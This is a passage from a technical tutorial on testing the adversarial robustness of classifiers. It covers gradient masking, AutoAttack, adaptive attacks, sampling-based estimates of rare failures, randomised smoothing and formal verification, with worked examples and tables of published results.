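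$$1 - P(A \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_A}}$$

which was 0.475 and is now about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. A program that stores probabilities as ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds $P(A \mid x)$ to exactly 1 and gets a gradient of exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and if it starts from the original input it stays there. The tester would record the input as robust.

Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack as a whole lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD work much better. The second loss in AutoAttack avoids the problem by dividing the margin by another difference between scores:

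$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged.

Nobody has to intend any of this. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data, which had become so confident that they often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. On a third network, the attack didn't improve steadily as the budget grew. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. (The standard one needs a third class, and these networks had two.)

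### Checking that the attack worked

After running AutoAttack, the tester should check whether the attacks ran properly, starting with whether they converged. If accuracy keeps falling with more steps or more random starts, the search hasn't finished and the score is too high. Even if accuracy has stopped falling, the score may still be too high. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early, at a lower loss than their self-adjusting version reaches, even after 1,000 steps.

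The next check is to raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. A maximum-norm budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. The classifier then gives every image the same answer, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10, so accuracy above 10% at that budget means the attack is failing. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image entirely, and accuracy should be zero.

These runs also give the owner a curve of accuracy against budget, which is more useful than a single score. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten Euclidean budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places across those budgets. An owner who doesn't know how large a change attackers will make may therefore pick the wrong model by ranking them only at the standard budget.

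The tester should then run attacks that don't use gradients, and give them plenty of attempts. Such attacks are useful against defences like k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to how they will change. The table combines results from Croce and Hein with later ones listed by RobustBench, all at a maximum-norm budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

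| Test of k-winners-take-all | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| Original paper's attack | 52.4% |
| FAB alone | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE alone | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR alone | 32.34% |
| Square Attack alone | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.50% |
| APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack | 7.40% |

Square Attack did better than the three attacks with full access to the network, which should never happen if the gradients are useful. This is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list:

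- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't bring more success.

Any of these five signs is a good reason to distrust the score, but testers have often wrongly treated the absence of all five as a reason to trust it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the signs don't cover every case of masking. They focused on defences that inject random noise into the network.

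### Attacks built for one defence

The last step is an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

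Two of their techniques are now standard. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps that have no useful gradient. For example, a defence might round every colour value before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and blocks the attack. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still accurate enough to guide the attack.

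The second technique deals with defences that change the input or the network at random. A single gradient then reflects one random draw $r$, so the attacker averages over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(x, r)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x, r_i)$$

Croce and Hein attacked three randomised models, averaging 20 draws per step, and measured accuracy 6 to 27 points lower than the original papers had reported.

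Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. This helped less than one would hope. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past them all without new techniques, although most of the defences had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking how the new one differed. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network that combined k-winners-take-all with adversarial training to 0.16%.

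They first read the paper and the code for reasons why the defence might fail. They then write the simplest loss that represents a successful attack, try to optimise it, and revise it based on what goes wrong. The loss has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always means the attack is closer to success. Otherwise even a perfect search can end at an input that the classifier gets right. Changing the goal sometimes makes the problem easier. For example, many defences detect adversarial images by looking for unusual activity inside the network. Against these, an attacker can pick an ordinary photograph of another class and alter the input until one of the network's inner layers responds to both images in the same way.

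The pattern has continued. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of research on robustness testing, describes two cases from 2025. One was diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input. Its robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of its randomness. The other was TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, which masks gradients under some training settings. A defence's good record therefore doesn't remove the need to test the particular model the owner has trained.

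Not every defence fails under adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One masked its gradients and failed. Another, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. At the largest perturbation budget, 16/255, attacks on this defence sometimes worked better with approximate gradients than with the true ones, so it may also mask its gradients to some extent.

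The same mistake has turned up in privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had used fixed attacks with fixed settings to test defences that alter gradients. Simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more private information against most of the defences.

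AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that nobody could. Agents were breaking some published defences by themselves in 2025, and in *Claudini* (2026) an agent devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining ideas from them. An owner can therefore have agents try many adaptive attacks at low cost, but a failed attempt by an agent proves no more than any other failure.

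### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks published models under a fixed threat model. Its main CIFAR-10 list, at 8/255, gives each model's score under AutoAttack next to the model's lowest known score under any attack. In the April 2026 copy, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues was first with 73.71%, and none of the 98 defended models was dated later than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists that network first. The lack of newer models may reflect researchers' low interest in this benchmark as much as the difficulty of improving on it.

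Several entries add a component to a network that is also listed without it, so we can see what the component contributes. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training.

| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
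| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| A neural differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seems to improve robustness under AutoAttack but slightly reduce it under the strongest known attack. That attack was APGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and AutoAttack plus adversarial examples transferred from the original network for the differential equation. The success of the transferred examples is another sign of masking, because the attacker did better by attacking a different model. We can't be sure that the components reduce robustness, since researchers may not have tried as hard to break the networks without them.

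With MeanSparse, the score of the top-ranked network fell by 2.18 points when the attack changed. For comparison, the 95% sampling error of a score from $n$ test images is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.737 \times 0.263}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

So the choice of attack mattered more than twice as much as which 10,000 images were in the test. A larger test set would have reduced the sampling error, but not the error from the choice of attack. Sampling error matters more in small tests, where it is about 1.7 points with 2,500 images and 2.7 with 1,000.

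AutoAttack is probably close to the best available attack for ordinary adversarially trained networks under the maximum norm, where researchers have used it most. Scionis and colleagues compared it with combinations of other attacks, using 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The combinations did slightly worse on average under the maximum norm, but under the Euclidean norm they did at least as well as AutoAttack on 29 of 30 models and lowered one ImageNet model's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Their attacks all rely on gradients, so this comparison can't rule out masking.

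### Other budgets, patches and rotations

A classifier's score at one budget guarantees very little about other kinds of change. If no maximum-norm change of up to 8/255 can fool a classifier on an image, then no change with a Euclidean length of up to 8/255 can either, because such a change can't move any single value by more than 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.03, far below the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Robustness beyond that guarantee depends on the particular model, so its owner has to test for it.

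Scionis and colleagues did so for three kinds of budget. Two limit the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm of the changes, and the third limits the sum of all the changes to 12, which is enough to move 12 colour values across their full range. This is a much smaller total than the 96 that results from changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few values. The first two rows compare networks of the same design from the same paper.

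| Budget used in adversarial training | Accuracy, sum of changes ≤ 12 | Accuracy, Euclidean ≤ 0.5 | Accuracy, maximum ≤ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Euclidean | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Maximum norm, best of its kind in the study | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Sum of changes | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Number of pixels changed | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

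Maximum-norm training protected well under the Euclidean budget but hardly at all against concentrated changes. An owner who picked the model with the best maximum-norm score would get one that fails on 92% of images when the attacker can concentrate the change. Of these six networks, the one with Euclidean training has the highest minimum score. It beats the network trained on all three budgets in every column, though the two also differ in other ways. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points mean little.

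Patches and rotations differ even more from the standard test. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image covers only 75 of the 3,072 colour values, but it can change each of them by up to 32 times the usual limit. Adversarial training at 8/255 doesn't include changes that large. *AUTO-ART* also describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Under the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing, even when their average results had improved. That result is less alarming if people could no longer recognise the images at the highest strengths.

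*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise concludes that adversarial training doesn't transfer across threat models. The practical answer is to test every kind of change that the threat model allows and count an image as safe only if it survives them all. The result still wouldn't cover a kind of change that nobody thought to test.

### A network intrusion detector

For tables of data, the tester first has to define which changes are legal. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that sorts network connections into normal traffic and types of intrusion. The classifier uses two numbers, including the amount of data sent, and two categories, the protocol and the state of the connection. The computer stores each category as a row of zeros with a single 1. An attack designed for images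 treats those entries like brightness values and can change them to any value.

| Attack on 1,000 connections | Records stay valid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% |
| A2PM, which respects the rules of the data | Yes | 11.3% |
| HopSkipJump, adapted to tables | Yes | 57.3% |
| Boundary Attack, adapted to tables | Yes | 90.1% |
| Zeroth-order optimisation, adapted to tables | Yes | 99.3% |
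| HopSkipJump, original image version | No | 18.8% |

The original HopSkipJump looks strong, but it put values as high as 247,739 where only 0 or 1 makes sense. Zeroth-order optimisation found no adversarial examples. It estimates gradients by making tiny changes to the input, and this classifier is built from decision trees, whose output stays constant until a value crosses a threshold. The failure is probably a natural case of gradient masking. A tester who tried only that attack would have reported 99.3% robust accuracy.

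Silva and colleagues combine three measures of damage into a robustness score from 0 to 100 and discount attacks that produce invalid records. When the score is based on the strongest attack for each measure, the classifier gets 13 with attacks suited to the data and 73 with the original image attacks. The 73 reflects unsuitable attacks rather than a robust classifier, as the researchers warn. Their standard score, which averages over the suitable attacks, is also misleading. It is 65, which they label "robust", although A2PM ruined the classifier in a fifth of a second and a real attacker would have no reason to use the attacks that failed.

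The 11.3% figure may be too pessimistic, because some of the successful attacks may be impossible in practice. A valid record is not necessarily a working intrusion, and switching protocol, for example, may stop the intrusion from working. To check, a tester would have to send the altered traffic over a real network.

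## Estimating rare failures by sampling and by proof

When an attack fails, the tester still doesn't know whether the classifier's errors are rare, well hidden or absent. Random sampling can estimate how rare they are, and a proof can show that there are none within a stated perturbation budget. Both methods can produce a figure like 99%, but the figure from sampling applies only to random perturbations, while the one from a proof also covers an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

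### Failure as a probability

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn perturbation of an input leaves the label correct. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, wrote its complement, the failure probability $I$, as an integral. With $m$ as the margin and $p(\delta)$ as a chosen distribution of perturbations,

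$$I(x) = \int \mathbf{1}\{m(x+\delta) \le 0\}\; p(\delta)\, d\delta, \qquad \text{PR}(x) = 1 - I(x)$$

The bold 1 equals one where the classifier is wrong and zero elsewhere, so the integral is the total probability of all perturbations that cause a mistake. The result depends on $p$ and can be very different for the same image under uniform and Gaussian noise, so a reported value can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution.

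The three-input classifier from the first section shows how far probabilistic robustness can be from robust accuracy. Three steps of PGD, well within a budget of 8/255, flipped its answer. If each input instead moves by a random amount drawn uniformly from the same budget, the classifier is wrong on 7.5% of draws. Its probabilistic robustness at that point is therefore 92.5%, although an attacker with the same budget always succeeds.

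### Counting failures

The simplest estimation method, plain Monte Carlo, is to draw $n$ perturbations, run the classifier on each and divide the number of failures by $n$. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

Often the tester sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $I$, the chance of $n$ draws without a failure is $(1-I)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

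$$I_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n draws produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 3,000 draws without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million draws without a failure. A single failure in n draws raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

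The limit applies to whatever the tester sampled. Taking 3,000 draws around one photograph gives a limit for that photograph, while taking one draw around each of 3,000 photographs gives a limit on the average. An average of 0.1% could mean that every photograph fails on one draw in a thousand or, much better for an attacker, that one photograph in a thousand fails on every draw.

Measuring a small rate takes far more draws than putting a limit on it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the error must be small relative to the rate, $I$, so the number of draws needed grows roughly as $1/I$. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about $100/I$ draws, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

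### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a method from physics that can estimate much smaller probabilities. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The score is $s = -m$, the margin with its sign reversed, so it rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake and reaches zero when the classifier makes one.

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from $p$ and compute the score of each.
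2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of them reach. If that score is above zero, set the level to zero.
3. Record the share of points that reach the level. This is usually 0.1.
4. Discard the other points and refill the set to $N$ by copying survivors at random.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. The steps also follow $p$, so the points spread out over the perturbations that reach the level, in the right proportions.
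6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The product is the failure probability, because reaching zero requires reaching every level on the way:

$$I = P(s \ge L_1) \times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \cdots \times P(s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

A linear classifier of small photographs gives an example with a known answer. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each colour value, and the margin under this noise has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. An ideal run then goes as follows.

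| Round | Level for the score | Share that reaches it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.72 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2.67 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −1.91 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1.28 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.74 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.287 | 0.000000287 |

The classifier fails about once in 3.5 million draws. With 1,000 points and 100 steps per point in each round, the run takes about 600,000 evaluations, and its standard error is at least 24% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 60 million draws to match that error, and 600,000 draws would most likely produce no failures.

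Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 could fail and 328 could not. Splitting sorted all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the eight rarest failures and typically took three minutes, compared with three seconds for splitting. On image networks with up to two million parameters, splitting and plain sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

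The smallest probabilities they reported are far too small for any such check. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they stopped each run at a probability of $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$, and treated anything rarer as zero. No classifier will ever process $10^{109}$ inputs, so a probability this small is useful only for comparing networks or following one network through its training. By tracking these estimates during training, they found that a network learning to withstand changes of up to 0.1 began to lose robustness to random changes of up to 0.3 after about 20 rounds.

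A positive estimate from splitting comes with actual failing inputs, so the tester can confirm that the classifier fails. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the method follows the score towards mistakes and can miss a small pocket of errors if the score does not rise around it. Taking too few random steps also makes the estimate less reliable, because the copies stay bunched around a few survivors. Webb and colleagues needed more steps for colour photographs than for digits, and increased the number until the estimate stopped changing.

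### Importance sampling

Another way to reach rare failures is to draw from a different distribution $q$ that produces them more often, then correct for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely it was under the real distribution:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{m(x+\delta_i) \le 0\}\;\frac{p(\delta_i)}{q(\delta_i)}, \qquad \delta_i \sim q$$

For the linear classifier above, a good choice of $q$ is the same Gaussian noise, re-centred on the nearest point of the decision boundary. The classifier then fails on half the draws, and about 100 draws give the same accuracy as splitting did with 600,000 evaluations.

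That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. A deep network can have many separate regions of error, and if $q$ covers only some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. Bai and colleagues (2020) find the regions by exact optimisation, which works for decision trees and for networks made of linear pieces. For a network that classifies telescope images from ten measurements, they found 217 separate points to centre the noise on.

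The search becomes very slow for images. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021), finding the first 100 points for a tiny digit classifier took a week, and there were probably many more. The estimate was nearly the same with one point as with 41, and 100,000 weighted draws agreed with ten million plain ones wherever plain sampling could measure the rate. The nearest region of error seems to have contained nearly all the probability of error. This may not be true of other networks, and the researchers warn about underestimates.

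Splitting is the safer default for a large model because it needs only the scores. Importance sampling is better when the tester already knows the main ways the model fails.

### Training for random perturbations

Several research groups have trained classifiers specifically for probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods, including ordinary and adversarial training, across 229 models and seven image datasets. The table shows some of its results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each colour value by at most the stated amount, where 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255.

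| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, noise up to 0.03 | PR, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On the most damaging noise draws | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

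AT-PR trains on adversarial examples from the middle of the largest region it can find where every input is misclassified. It had the best probabilistic robustness of the five, but took five times as long to train as the PGD network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target it separately.

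That conclusion depends on how they count. They compute probabilistic robustness only over images that the network labels correctly without noise. This is reasonable, because repeating a wrong answer isn't robustness, but an owner also cares about the images the network got wrong. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that stay correct under noise of up to 0.03, which is 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for PGD training. If mild random noise is the only threat, the ordinary network is the better choice. At 0.12 the order reverses, with 44.6% for ordinary training and 79.5% for PGD training.

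Two of the same researchers have since proposed a dedicated method. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They state it in terms of the overlap between two distributions, but it simplifies to something familiar. If the classifier is wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the usual loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A quantity that is never negative can't often be far above its own average, and therefore

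$$I(x) \le \frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\ln 2}$$

For example, an average loss of 0.07 guarantees a failure rate of at most about 10%. To lower this limit, the method generates adversarial examples with a partly random search and trains on them, giving slightly less weight to the most extreme ones.

On CIFAR-10, using the same network design as in the table, this raised probabilistic robustness at a noise scale of 0.2 from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%. At a scale of 0.1, the gain was only 0.27 points. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. Removing the weighting lowered probabilistic robustness at a scale of 0.2 by 0.81 points. But with the suggested setting, an example with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. Such a small change in weight seems unlikely to explain the difference, some of which may be chance variation between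 training runs.

### Noise and attackers who search

Researchers disagree about how much these estimates matter for security. Webb and colleagues argue that some risk is acceptable in most applications, so knowing how common failures are is more useful than knowing that one exists. *PRBench* calls probabilistic robustness arguably more relevant to real applications than worst-case robustness.

The case for relying on probabilistic robustness is weak when an attacker searches for failures. The network trained on uniform noise withstands 99.12% of random perturbations, but AutoAttack fools it on every image. The newer training method improved one measure while making the other much worse, so an owner can't assume that models will rank the same under attack as they do by probabilistic robustness. Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure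 may matter more than how common failures are, and that their method may miss failures that an adversary would find.

A high value therefore can't clear a classifier of vulnerability to attack. A low value does count against it, because an attacker who simply adds random noise succeeds at the rate $I$ on each try. (The next section deals with repeated tries.)

Failures under heavy noise can reveal still more, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable. The distance to the nearest error is then

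$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the two-spheres result of Gilmer and colleagues. A classifier that is right on 99% of draws with $\sigma = 0.1$ has an error at a distance of 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, because it is spread over 3,072 values, so the attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as large.

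The linear classifier from the splitting example is an extreme case. It fails once in 3.5 million draws, which puts its boundary five standard deviations away. With $\sigma = 0.05$, that distance is 0.25, half the common Euclidean budget of 0.5, so an attacker with that budget always succeeds. Even a failure rate of one in a trillion would put the boundary only 0.35 away.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

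The formula gives a quick estimate for a whole test set, but it can be far off for a single image. For a photograph of a panda, the formula used the noise errors in one class to predict an adversarial example of that class at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

Testing in Gaussian noise can also expose a defence that only appears to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that were already known to mask gradients, and none did better in noise than an undefended network. The test takes little compute, and it uses no gradients, so masking doesn't affect it. But it can give a false alarm. One adversarially trained digit classifier withstood small attacks without improving in noise, because its boundary is far from flat.

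### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns this rough relation into a guarantee by changing the classifier. The new classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker has to move the input to change that answer.

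Suppose $f$ answers "cat" on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The least favourable arrangement of errors that is consistent with $p_A$ puts them all beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that worst case, the share of "cat" answers after the shift is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

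"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which is true for every shift shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a $p_A$ of at least 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. Ford and colleagues used the same formula, but they had to assume a flat boundary, whereas here a flat boundary is the worst case. The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size or design. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so it doesn't apply if the owner deploys the original $f$.

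The value of $p_A$ has to come from sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many give that answer.
3. Compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the answer and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

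If an owner certifies 10,000 images this way, up to ten of the certificates may be wrong. The reasoning behind the 3/n rule also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies the radius is then 3.8 times $\sigma$, and a million copies raise it only to about 4.35 times $\sigma$.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

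| Certified radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The figures date from 2019, so they are a better guide to the trade-off than to current performance. Certification was also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, though an ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds.

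The radii are smaller than they look. A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change a single colour value across its full range, but if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, each value can change by only about two-thirds of a brightness level. For a CIFAR-10 image, the radius of 1.16 guarantees safety against changes of up to about 5.3 levels per value, which is less than the usual 8.

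### Exact and conservative verification

In verification, we try to prove that the network itself, with no added noise, is safe. An exact method either finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the answer or proves that none exists. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, meaning their inputs are positive, the network is linear and easy to check. A solver works through the possible on-off patterns and discards large groups of them at a time.

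The number of patterns can double with each added unit, and no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size needed special training that limited what they could learn.

Conservative methods are faster. They compute, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce, and certify the input if no value in the final range changes the answer. The ranges are often too wide, so these methods may fail to certify a safe input. For example, if two units both carry the same number $x$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but a method that tracks only ranges computes a range from −2 to 2.

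Verification and attack approach the truth from opposite sides. For one classifier, one test set and one budget,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a method certifies 40% of images and the best attack leaves 55% correctly classified, the true share that withstands every allowed attack is between 40% and 55%. The 15% in between are images that have been neither broken nor proved safe. Reporting both numbers gives a much clearer account than reporting either alone.

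### The CLEVER score

CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, tries to estimate the safe distance for networks that are too large to verify. If the margin can't fall by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then no change smaller than $m(x)/L$ can use it up. For a deep network nobody knows $L$, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Pick many random points near the input and compute how steeply the margin changes at each.
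2. Divide the points into batches and keep the steepest value from each batch.
3. Fit a distribution for extreme values to these maxima. It has an upper end point, and that end point is the estimate of $L$.
4. Divide the margin by the estimate. If the result exceeds the radius of the region sampled, report that radius instead.

The safe distance is exact for the three-input linear classifier. Under the maximum norm, the steepness is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 6, and the margin is 0.1, so the safe distance is 0.1/6, or 4.25/255. This is consistent with the earlier result, where two steps of 2/255 left the classifier's answer unchanged and a third flipped it.

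The score can be badly wrong on a deep network. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. If a defence flattens the gradients at most points, CLEVER estimates a small $L$ and gives a large safe distance, even though adversarial examples remain close by. In an extreme case, rounding every colour value leaves no useful gradient and drives the score to its maximum.

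*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER avoids the most common cause of vanishing gradients because it uses raw scores rather than probabilities. That's correct, since multiplying all the scores by 1,000, which made PGD fail in the previous section, multiplies the margin and its slope by the same factor and leaves CLEVER unchanged. The paper adds that if many random points are sampled, some are likely to fall outside any masked region. It treats steps such as rounding separately.

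The argument about random points is less convincing, because an attacker may easily reach a steep region that is too small for random points to hit. Webb and colleagues also report that CLEVER's score is often larger than a change already known to fool the network, so the score isn't a true lower bound on the change needed. CLEVER can help rank similar models that don't mask their gradients, but it shouldn't appear in a safety case as a guarantee.

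### What a certificate leaves out

Even a correct certificate covers only changes of the stated kind. Changing each colour value in a 5 by 5 pixel patch of a CIFAR-10 image by half its range produces a change with a Euclidean length of 4.3, nearly four times the radius of 1.16. Shifts, rotations and changes of lighting can easily be larger. Training a network to resist one kind of change can also make it less accurate under others. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 55% of images correctly under a severe loss of contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinarily trained one.

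A certificate also does not mean that the answer is right. A smoothed classifier can be certifiably stable on an image it has mislabelled, and the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept their certified answers even when the images had changed enough for people to see a different digit. Certified accuracy excludes mislabelled images by counting only correct answers, but this requires knowing the true labels, which are available for test images but not for new inputs in use.

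The deployed system must also match the one in the proof. With smoothing, the program has to add the same noise at the same point in the process, and small differences can have large effects. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. It labelled 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% in a published version of the same test saved as JPEG files, although a person could hardly see the difference.

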